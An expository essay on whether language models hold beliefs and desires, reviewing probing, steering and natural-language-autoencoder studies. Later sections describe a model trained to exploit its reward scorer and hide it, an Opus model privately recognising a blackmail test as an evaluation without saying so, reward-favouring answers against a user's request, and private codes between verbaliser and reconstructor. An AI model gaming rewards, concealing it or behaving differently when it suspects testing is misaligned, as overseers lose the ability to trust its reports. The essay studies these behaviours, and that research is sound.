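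A utility scale can also hide how unstable the choices are. If each pair of outcomes is shown in both orders and a model always picks the first option, each outcome wins half of its comparisons, and the method assigns them all the same utility. It would do the same for a model that answers at random and for one that is indifferent between the outcomes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning by Khan and colleagues (2025) that the format of the questions strongly affects which preferences researchers find. Combining the two orders averages over one source of instability, so the result may describe a preference that the model doesn't show in either order.

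A model's utility scale may show only which of two outcomes it prefers, as Chalmers noted of utility in general. For example, a person can prefer a cold to pneumonia without wanting a cold. To find out whether a model wants an outcome, a researcher would need to let it choose between that outcome and leaving things as they are.

### A direction for preferred tasks

Gilg and colleagues used a similar scale but had the models choose between tasks and then carry them out, which is closer to action than ranking descriptions. Their 6,000 tasks included maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. They fitted utilities to the choices of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, and trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of the user's turn. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they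 left an entire topic out of the training, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87.

They call the probe's direction a preference vector. To check that the probe did more than detect the topic, they trained a second probe on the output of a separate model that only encodes text. The second probe's input contained information about the tasks' content but not the activations of the model making the choices, and its predictions were worse.

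The researchers then changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. This partly solves the problem of missing labels, because a researcher who tells a model "you adore cheese" knows which way its preferences should move. For tasks about cheese and other named subjects, changes in the preference vector's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the model's choices.

A prompt that gave the model an evil persona reversed the difference between its scores for harmful and harmless tasks. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful tasks, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote the start of a reply that carried out the task. Gemma's score averaged 4.52 lower for the harmful versions with its usual assistant persona, but 1.15 higher with the evil persona. The text-only probe still scored the harmful versions lower, so the conversation's content alone doesn't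 easily explain the reversal.

To test whether Gemma uses the vector when choosing between two tasks, they also added it to the activations at the words describing one task and subtracted it from those at the words describing the other. Gemma chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the change. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

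The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. The vector in Qwen may correlate with preferences without influencing them, or the researchers may have steered along the wrong direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three other models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best one for changing it. Even in Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

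The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. The two groups' average scores were 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen true statement and a randomly chosen false one would score in the expected order about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes also distinguish good conduct from bad, so belief probes and preference probes seem to pick up some of the same things. Gilg and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a single direction in another Qwen model that affects judgements of value, sentiment and truth.

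Gilg and colleagues treat the result about truth as a sign that the vector generalises, since an assistant should prefer saying true things. That is reasonable, but the vector might instead represent how well something fits the character the model is playing, which could explain their results as a whole. A helpful assistant says true things and avoids harmful tasks, an evil character chooses harmful tasks, and a lover of cheese chooses cheese. Adding the vector during open-ended conversation made the evil character more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, which this explanation would also predict.

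The researchers consider a similar possibility, that the vector tracks obedience to the prompt describing the character. They object that steering can make the model choose a task that conflicts with the prompt. But if the vector represents what suits the character, adding it to an unsuitable task could make that task seem suitable. A better test would use a character who hates washing up but always does it when asked. Washing up should get a low score if the vector represents what the character wants, and a high score if it represents what the character is likely to do.

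This work gives good evidence for ranking but little for the other three marks of desire. A model's choice between two tasks doesn't show whether it would look for another way to get the one it prefers. The main experiments also don't test whether a preference survives an interruption, or whether a task's score falls once the model believes that someone has already done it. Gilg and colleagues claim only that the vector is an evaluative representation, meaning that it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. They don't claim that it is the only one, since they also found several perpendicular directions that predict preferences.

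Research on emotions provides similarly limited evidence of desire. According to Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions influence what the model writes. Fear can make someone want to leave, but a direction for fear doesn't specify what the model would be trying to get away from.

### Are the preferences stable enough?

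Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence that language models represent the world is quite strong, but the evidence that they have robust dispositions to act is inconclusive. This uncertainty about action matters for belief as well as desire. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together to explain behaviour. On this view, a model could represent a door and still have no attitudes about it, because its behaviour is too disorganised to be explained this way. Representationalists require internal states that play the right causal role, which includes guiding action.

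Some of the behaviour does look organised. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Mei and colleagues (2024), who had models play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The model behind an early version of ChatGPT made higher offers after it had played the responder. More recent coding agents can break a large job into parts, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. This is much better evidence than the game result that models use whatever means they believe will work. An agent that stops once the tests pass also fits the pattern of a desire that lapses when satisfied.

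Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about attributing desires to agents. The user sets the goal, the agent often starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training and prompts may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two seem less serious, because an employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it, and a person can have a desire for only a few minutes. But if small changes in wording change what the agent pursues, it may have no goal that explains its behaviour across those changes.

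They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models, and they offer two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An agent playing chess wants to win, even if another conversation with the same model is about poetry. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the different behaviour, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve that goal.

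The experiments with personas fit the first reply better. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so the two characters want different things if they want anything. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of the single set of preferences behind all the personas that we would expect if the second reply were right. The personas did share some machinery, however. The vector trained on the assistant's choices predicted the evil persona's utilities with a weak correlation of 0.24, and steering with it controlled the choices of every persona they tested in Gemma. But probes didn't transfer at all between Qwen's assistant and a version that the researchers had trained to be a sadist.

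Another problem with the first reply is that if a slight rewording creates a new agent with new desires, instability can never count as evidence against desires, and we can infer little about what one agent wants from what another wants. The reply is more plausible if each agent's goal stays the same through small changes within its own conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest testing how a model's strategy in games changes with the prompt. Recording the preference vector during the same games could help explain any changes. If a rewording changes the model's moves but not the ranking of possible results along the vector, the model may have found a different route to the same goal. If the ranking changes too, the rewording has probably changed the goal.

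## Telling apart different attitudes to the same proposition

Truth probes and preference vectors come from separate experiments, but the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found also distinguishes true statements from false ones. A crossed design could separate belief from desire by varying the attitude while holding the proposition fixed, and vice versa.

### Crossing belief with desire

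Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a grid. A large meal is behind a door to the east, which may be locked. The key is far to the west, and a snack is to the north. The meal is worth 10 to the agent and the snack 4. The agent loses 1 by walking to the door or the snack, and a total of 8 by fetching the key, unlocking the door and going through it.

Let *p* be the agent's credence that the door is open, and *d* the value it places on the door being open for its own sake. The expected values are:

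- East, to the door: 10*p* − 1 + *dp*
- West, for the key: 10 − 8 + *d*
- North, to the snack: 4 − 1 + *dp*

| *p* | *d* | East | West | North | The agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | North |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 3 | East |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 | West |
| 0.9 | 5 | 12.5 | 7 | 7.5 | East |

Strengthening the belief that the door is open sends the agent to the door, and strengthening the desire for it to be open sends the agent for the key. If a researcher has found an activation direction connected with the door being open but doesn't know which attitude it represents, they can add it to the activations of an agent that would otherwise go north and see which way the agent turns. The same experiment wouldn't reveal the desire in an agent already confident that the door is open, because that agent goes east whether or not it has the desire.

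Without the snack, an agent that only wanted the meal would fetch the key whenever it thought the door was locked, so the researcher couldn't tell whether it also wanted the door open for its own sake.

Another test is to show the agent contrary evidence. If the agent sees that the door is shut, its belief that the door is open should weaken, but its desire for the door to be open should not. An agent walking east because of the belief should turn back, while one walking west for the key should carry on. A supposition that the door is open can also survive contrary evidence, but it shouldn't make the agent walk anywhere. It should only affect the agent's answers to questions such as which route would be shortest if the door were open. The test doesn't work if the researcher adds the direction again at every step, because the evidence then can't reduce it.

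A proposition about the door is a good choice because the agent can't open the door just by expecting it to open. "The assistant refuses the request" would be a poor choice for a language model. The model writes the assistant's reply, so a confident prediction of a refusal and a desire for one could both produce a refusal.

The other half of the design replaces the door with something else, such as a gate. Suppose a network represents the belief that the door is open as (2, 0, 1) and the desire that it be open as (2, 0, −1). Only the last entry differs, so it may represent the attitude. If it does, and the belief that the gate is open is (0, 2, 1), subtracting 2 from the last entry should turn that belief into a desire and make the agent fetch the gate's key. If the subtraction has no effect, the last entry probably represents something specific to the door.

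A network that worked this way would face the binding problem as soon as it had two attitudes. Believing that the gate is open and wanting the door open add up to (0, 2, 1) + (2, 0, −1) = (2, 2, 0), which is also the sum for believing that the door is open and wanting the gate open. The network would have to bind each attitude to its proposition or store the attitude separately from the content.

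### The maze network

An intervention can have a large, predictable effect without showing which attitude it changed. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict whether the network would reach the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

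A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations are high where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze, and checked the network's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. In another experiment, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5. The network then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

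The edit may have given the network a false belief about where the cheese is, or a new goal of reaching that part of the maze. Mini and colleagues mostly describe their interventions as steering the network's goals. But in an appendix they compare one intervention to hiding the cheese from view, which sounds more like changing a belief.

For that intervention, they subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference, the "cheese vector", from the activations made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A weaker desire for cheese should make the network less interested in cheese anywhere, so this result is evidence against the vector representing how much the network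 wants cheese. The vector could still represent a goal of reaching a particular square, since that would also depend on position.

Another result favours belief a little more. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the training corner, the network ignored the false location, much as it often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner. This makes sense if the network treats the cheese as being at the edited location and then decides whether to go there. But the edit could also have created a goal of reaching that square that was too weak to outweigh the network's attraction to the corner.

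A network that sometimes avoids cheese would provide a clearer test. If the edit changes where the network believes the cheese is, the network should move away from the edited square when it is avoiding cheese. If the edit instead gives the network a goal of reaching that square, the network should move towards it.

The actual network seems to use the cheese's location only to decide where to go, so there may be no fact about whether the 11 channels represent a belief or a goal. The researchers could redirect the network by changing a single activation whose position on the map they knew, so the difficulty doesn't come from overlapping directions.

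### Belief and reality in the same text

The language model experiments by Steele and colleagues come closer to a crossed design, although they compare belief with reality rather than with desire. A typical text reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It then continues with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is", and the model supplies the colour. Models usually give the real colour after "The cup is".

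A model could get some of these right by repeating the most recent colour, so the researchers put the two sentences in random order. Models without chat training still tended to repeat the last colour, and the researchers corrected this by starting the prompt with a few solved examples. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, so copying their form wouldn't help.

To find where the model keeps the colour, the researchers replaced part of an activation with the same part of an activation from another text. If *h* is the original activation, *h*′ is the one from the other text and *P* picks out the part to replace, the result is

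*h* − *Ph* + *Ph*′.

For example, if *h* is (3, 1, 4), *h*′ is (−2, 5, 6) and *P* picks out the first entry, the result is (−2, 1, 4). In practice, *P* picks out a small set of directions, eight in several of the experiments. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and used training to find the directions whose replacement most reliably changed the model's answer to the colour in the other text.

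They first did this at the word for the colour. They trained one set of directions to change the model's answers about Anna's belief, then used the same directions on questions about reality. The directions had nearly as much effect on the reality answers, and directions trained on reality also worked for belief. The average transfer was 95% in Qwen 2.5 14B, 89% in Mistral 7B and 87% in OLMo 2 7B, compared with about 3% for random directions. It was 94% in the Qwen model when the texts were about materials instead of colours. Steele and colleagues call this part of the activation a value slot. It holds "blue" or "red" without determining whether the colour is what Anna believes or what is real.

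The word's full activation does contain information about whether a colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. In one Qwen model, a linear probe distinguished the two cases perfectly. But the directions that control the answer work the same way in both cases, so a researcher who relied on this probe might mistakenly conclude that she had found how the model represents belief.

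The researchers found the difference between belief and reality at the last word of the question. For example, given the text about Anna's cup and the question "The cup is", the model would answer "red". The researchers replaced part of the activation at the end of the question with the same part from a text stating a belief about a different object and colour, such as a green bowl. If the replacement carried a colour, the model would answer "green". If it carried an instruction to look up a belief, the model would answer "blue". The model switched to the believed colour from the original text every time. The reverse replacement made it answer a question about Anna's belief with the real colour, also every time.

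Steele and colleagues call these parts of the activation "routers". The routers for belief and reality are nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of 0.19 to 0.28 between their closest directions. Using the wrong router produced at most 28% of the right router's effect. Before testing Mistral and OLMo, the researchers had set 30% as the limit for calling the routers separate.

The models also seem to use the routers in ordinary runs. Removing the belief router from OLMo's activations, without replacing it, reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to 0%. Removing the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In one Qwen model, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on a single verb.

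One control failed in the Qwen models. Adding the belief router to a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the answer. The texts are also very simple, with a few sentence patterns, a small set of colours and short names, so it is unclear whether models keep beliefs and reality apart in the same way when they read a novel. The main tests of the value slot used 96 texts for each model, and the main tests of the routers used 90.

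### Beliefs the model has to work out

The texts about Anna's cup state her belief outright. In another set of texts, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna, so the model has to work out that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Changing which painter Carol sees changed the model's answer about 99% of the time. This test is similar to the evidence test for the door, except that a character sees the evidence and the model has to infer how it affects her belief.

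Steele and colleagues also tested what GPT-4o mini does when evidence conflicts with a stated belief. If the text said what colour a character believed an object to be, and she then saw someone paint it a different colour, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. If she didn't see this happen, the model gave the old colour 84% of the time. The model therefore usually changes the belief it attributes to the character when she has a reason to change it. The experiment tested only the model's answers, not its activations.

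Inferred and stated beliefs use much of the same value slot. In the models without chat training, directions trained on one kind had 74% to 97% of their usual effect on the other. A researcher who finds a belief's content in this slot therefore can't assume that the text stated it. The model might have inferred it from what the character saw, by the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues describe.

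### Hypotheticals, paintings and the past

Stories contain many other things that are not currently real. A companion paper by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, covers nine such contexts, including paintings, dreams, films, hypothetical situations and the past. For example, a cup might be blue in reality and green in a painting. The researchers trained a set of directions to control the model's answer in one context, then tested it in the others. They scored the results with the formula

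(*t* − *r*) / (*o* − *r*),

where *t* is how often the directions change the answer in the new context, *r* is how often random directions do, and *o* is how often the trained directions change it in their original context. If these were 82%, 36% and 100%, the score would be 0.46/0.64, or about 0.72. The real scores averaged 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 0.89 for Pythia 2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3 3B. The researchers had decided in advance that anything from 0.7 up would count as a shared mechanism, so two of the three models only just passed.

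Directions trained on "If things were different, the cup would be green" could therefore control the models' answers about what Alice believes. The models did not separate belief from hypothetical situations any more sharply than from the other contexts. This is a problem for attempts to distinguish belief from supposition by finding a direction for each.

But each of these texts contained only one alternative to reality, so directions that mean "not the real colour" would pass the test just as well as directions that mean "the colour in this context". A text with a real red cup, a blue cup in Anna's belief and a green cup in a painting would distinguish the two. Steele and colleagues leave open whether two such unreal contexts have separate routers. In larger models, they did find separate routers for what a character believes now and what she used to believe, and neither affected answers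 about the other belief. Models can therefore do more than switch between "real" and "unreal", at least in some cases.

The companion paper also shows that changing a model's answer need not change what it infers. The text gave an object's colour and a rule for sorting objects, such as blue and green ones go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen, directions trained to change the colour the model named always changed it, but never changed who the model said would get the object. Other directions always changed who would get the object, but changed the named colour only 32% of the time. The two effects were less separate in Falcon3, where the directions for naming the colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

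If the model believed, in the ordinary sense, that the object was blue, one change should have affected both answers. In the door example, a researcher could get the answer she wanted about whether the door was open without changing where the agent walks, so she needs to record both the answer and the agent's path.

### Where to look for the attitude

If models generally work as these experiments suggest, the directions that carry "the cup is blue" do not show who believes it, or whether anyone does. Separating those directions perfectly would not help, because the difference appears when the model uses the content to answer. A thought log that recorded only the value slot would list the colour under the same heading whether it was Anna's mistaken belief or the cup's real colour. This ambiguity arises because the researcher is reading the wrong part of the network, not because the directions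 overlap or because belief lacks an agreed definition. She can correct it by also looking at the end of the question.

The correction covers only a narrow range of attitudes. Anna's beliefs are not the model's, and "in reality" refers to what is true in the text, which the model may or may not accept. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether what they found meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief.

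They did not test desire either. Researchers could extend their method with sentences such as "Anna wants the cup to be blue. She believes it is green. In reality it is red." If the same value slot held all three colours, they could look for a third router that selects what Anna wants. That would compare belief with desire, although both would still be attitudes the model attributes to Anna rather than its own.

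### Attributed beliefs and the model's own

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tried to separate a model's own beliefs from those of a character. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained two probes. One predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether Noor would think it was true.

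They applied the probes to Mistral 7B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Many heads contained information about what was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting what Noor thought, but probes on some heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads contained information about both what was true and what Noor thought, so probes on them could also indicate whether Noor was mistaken.

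These representations affected the model's answers. Mistral originally got 95% of questions right when the character knew about the change and 33% when she didn't. Zhu and colleagues then shifted its activations in the direction for statements that the character believes but that are false in the story. Accuracy rose to 66% when the character didn't know about the change, but fell to 85% when she did. Shifting along random directions, or along the direction for the character's belief alone, made almost no difference.

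The "self" in the paper's title is the view of a reader who knows everything that happens in the story. The researchers treat this view as the model's own belief, but a model can represent that the pitcher contains almond milk without believing that Noor or her pitcher exists. Their probes separate a character's view from the narrator's, much as Steele and colleagues' routers do.

A test of the model's own beliefs needs a third answer, different from both what the character thinks and what is true in the story. Slocum and colleagues' implanted claims could provide one. Suppose training has led a model to treat 450°F as the right temperature for baking cakes. A researcher could give it a story set in a world where cakes bake at 350°F and Noor thinks the temperature is 400°F, then ask what Noor thinks, what is true in the story and what temperature to use in a real kitchen. If the activations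 at the end of the last question led to the answer 450°F in a different way from how the activations for the other two questions led to their answers, that would be evidence of a separate representation of what the model itself accepts.

### Belief, value and action in one agent

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated both what an agent believes and what it values. The agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a grid much like the one in the door example. At each step, it received a text map of the whole grid, reasoned about what to do and moved one square. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, totalling 3,194 moves.

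They estimated beliefs with separate probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They multiplied the three probabilities to get a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the game. For values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its choices. They assumed that the probability of choosing a move is e^*g*(*s*) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four moves, where *g*(*s*) is the value of the state that the move leads to. They then fitted the values to the agent's actual moves.

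The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the agent made, both calculated from the agent's estimated beliefs. In the second row of the door table, going east is worth 8 and going north 3, so the gap would be 5 if the agent went north. The researchers also calculated how much the agent would gain from knowing the true state. If it knew whether the door was open, it would go east for 9 when the door was open and north for 3 when it was shut. Its average would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4, which is 0.4 more than the 8 it expects from going east without that knowledge.

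To see what reasoning changes, Okcu and colleagues compared these moves with ones the model made when they required an immediate answer.

| Measure | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Gain from knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Probe accuracy: door open or shut | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe accuracy: exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |

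After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though the probes read those beliefs less accurately, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a clearer representation of the grid. In three cases, the agent also walked into a wall despite saying, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

The estimate of value is the weakest part of the study. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning; random guessing would predict 25%. An agent that always acted on its desires would still show a large gap if the researchers had misjudged those desires. They also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall in the gap could reflect a better estimate of value rather than a better match between belief and action. Okcu and colleagues warn that their method infers preferences and does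 not recover the model's true values.

The interventions changed the model's choice of move, which comes after both belief and desire, rather than changing belief and desire separately. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that named another move as correct usually made it switch, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when it was already at least 95% confident. Changing its activations was much less effective. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction.

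A researcher could use the same grid for the door test with two changes. First, she would need to move the goal to the near side of the door. The agent always needs the key to reach the goal in the current grid, so fetching the key doesn't show that it wants the door open for its own sake. Second, she would need to hide whether the door is open, which the map currently shows the agent. She could then strengthen the agent's belief that the door is open and see whether it goes to the door and turns back when it sees the lock.

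## Translating activations into sentences

A probe gives a number, and the researcher has to decide which attitude the number measures. Several newer methods train another language model to describe activations in English, so the output can name the attitude, as in "the model believes that it is being tested". The researcher still has to find out whether the word "believes" reflects something in the activation or only the describing model's usual phrasing.

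### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of language models to translate activations into English and back. Like a sparse autoencoder, each pair learns by compressing activations and rebuilding them, but the compressed version is a text of up to about 500 tokens instead of a few dictionary entries.

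Both models start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed request to describe an activation, and the researchers insert the activation where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The second model, the reconstructor, receives the passages but not the activation, and produces a list of numbers. Training brings the reconstructor's numbers closer to the activation and makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a close match.

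The researchers score each pair as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

If the two errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The pairs for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

The score can be high even when the text isn't readable English, because training could lead the two models to use a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus text and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" when it predicts the next words. This stage alone produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and a penalty in later training kept the verbaliser close to the style it had learned. The verbaliser's way of describing activations therefore comes partly from Opus's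 guesses about what a language model is thinking.

### How accurate the descriptions are

The verbaliser's descriptions have led to some discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a foreign speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

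In another test, an automated auditor had to explain the odd behaviour of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Developers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the result depended on the layer, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular quirks but not the scoring system behind them.

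Many details in the descriptions are false. One description of a text about Korean history named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction of the activations improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that better reconstruction makes the descriptions more informative, but also makes them express that information less reliably and less clearly.

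Two later studies show why reconstruction does so little to remove false details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released autoencoder for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the rebuilt activation noticeably worse. The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test often misses information that is there. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test found it only 28% of the time.

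*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to compare the right description of an activation with alternatives. The right description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the right one won only 60.2% of the time on average, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. Two descriptions that differ in a single claim are almost the same text, so the reconstructor turns them into almost the same numbers.

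Both studies tested claims about the text the model was reading, and anyone can check such claims against the text. There is no comparable record for checking a claim about what the model believed.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether it would resort to blackmail. In the scenario, the model learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one run, it chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbaliser's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that in such cases Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

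To measure this more widely, they picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. Another model judged whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation. A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its descriptions did. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being evaluated.

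These percentages are a poor measure of how confident the model was. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake, because each has 50 chances to be flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

They made three comparisons, and each came out as they had predicted:

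- Awareness was generally higher in evaluations than in ordinary use. Among 50 real coding sessions, only two counted as aware.
- Steering the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested raised or lowered the measure in all six evaluations they tried.
- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise.

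This is good evidence that the activations contain something connected with testing and that the verbaliser responds to it. It is much less certain that this something is a belief. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a state representing the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way in all three comparisons.

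Some details of the audit support their objection. The two coding sessions that counted as aware were both conversations about designing evaluations. Testing was the topic, but a model helping someone write a test needn't believe that it is being tested. The judge also counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known set of programming problems. Recognising the format gives a model a reason to suspect a test, but it needn't believe that it is in one, just as a student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook without thinking that she is sitting the exam.

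The suspicion may also have come from the verbaliser. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under study, so if it can work out from an activation that the story involves an engineer, an affair and a planned shutdown, it may then infer that the story is suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

A crossed design like the one for belief and desire could help here. In one conversation, a teacher asks for help with a benchmark question she plans to discuss in class. In another, an ordinary-looking request comes with convincing evidence that it is part of a test. The measure should be higher in the second conversation if it tracks belief, and higher in the first if it tracks format. The topic of testing would still need a control, such as a third conversation with convincing evidence that somebody else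 is being tested.

### Swapping the attitude word

In a different experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbaliser's descriptions to try to change Opus's behaviour. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one activation, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to Opus's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often.

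They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might equally be a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output. The edit changed the proposition from "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized" but not the attitude, so it couldn't show which attitude the model had. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

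Sometimes the human reader supplies the attitude. When Opus was about to complete a couplet, the verbaliser produced a description of a verse likely to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this a plan, but the description they edited reads more like a prediction of how the text will continue. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the model's internal state affects the rhyme, but either a plan or a prediction would do that in a system that writes whatever it predicts.

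A more direct check would change only the attitude word and measure whether the reconstructed activation matches the original less closely. Suppose the original activation is (4, 2, 1). The numbers for each reconstruction are also invented.

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The model believes that it is being tested | (4, 1, 1) | 1 |
| The model thinks that it is being tested | (4, 1, 0) | 2 |
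| The model hopes that it is being tested | (4, 1, −1) | 5 |
| The model believes that it is being paid | (0, 1, 1) | 17 |

The second row shows the effect of changing the wording while keeping nearly the same meaning. The last row shows that the reconstructor responds to the proposition. Replacing "believes" with "hopes" adds 4 to the error, while replacing it with "thinks" adds only 1, so the word "believes" seems to help identify the activation. If "hopes" had added no more than "thinks", the reconstruction would have given no reason to prefer belief to hope.

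No published study appears to have run this test. Dingeto's changes to single claims come closest. They also suggest that the test would often detect no difference, since a reconstructor that barely responds to a changed fact may not respond to a changed verb. A null result would therefore not settle whether the activation carries the attitude.

A positive result would also need a control for private codes between the verbaliser and the reconstructor. In experiments with artificial data, Dingeto found that verbalisers and reconstructors trained together developed such codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A pair might use "believes" as a code for exam questions and "wants" for shopping lists. Dingeto detected the codes by substituting a separately trained reconstructor, and the same substitution would work for attitude words.

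Even with an independent reconstructor, a description could score well while using the wrong word. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can pick out a state without correctly explaining what it does, as "the Lone Star State" picks out Texas without explaining why a model is representing it. If people usually write "believes" when they discuss tests, the word could help the reconstructor locate the activation whatever the model's attitude was.

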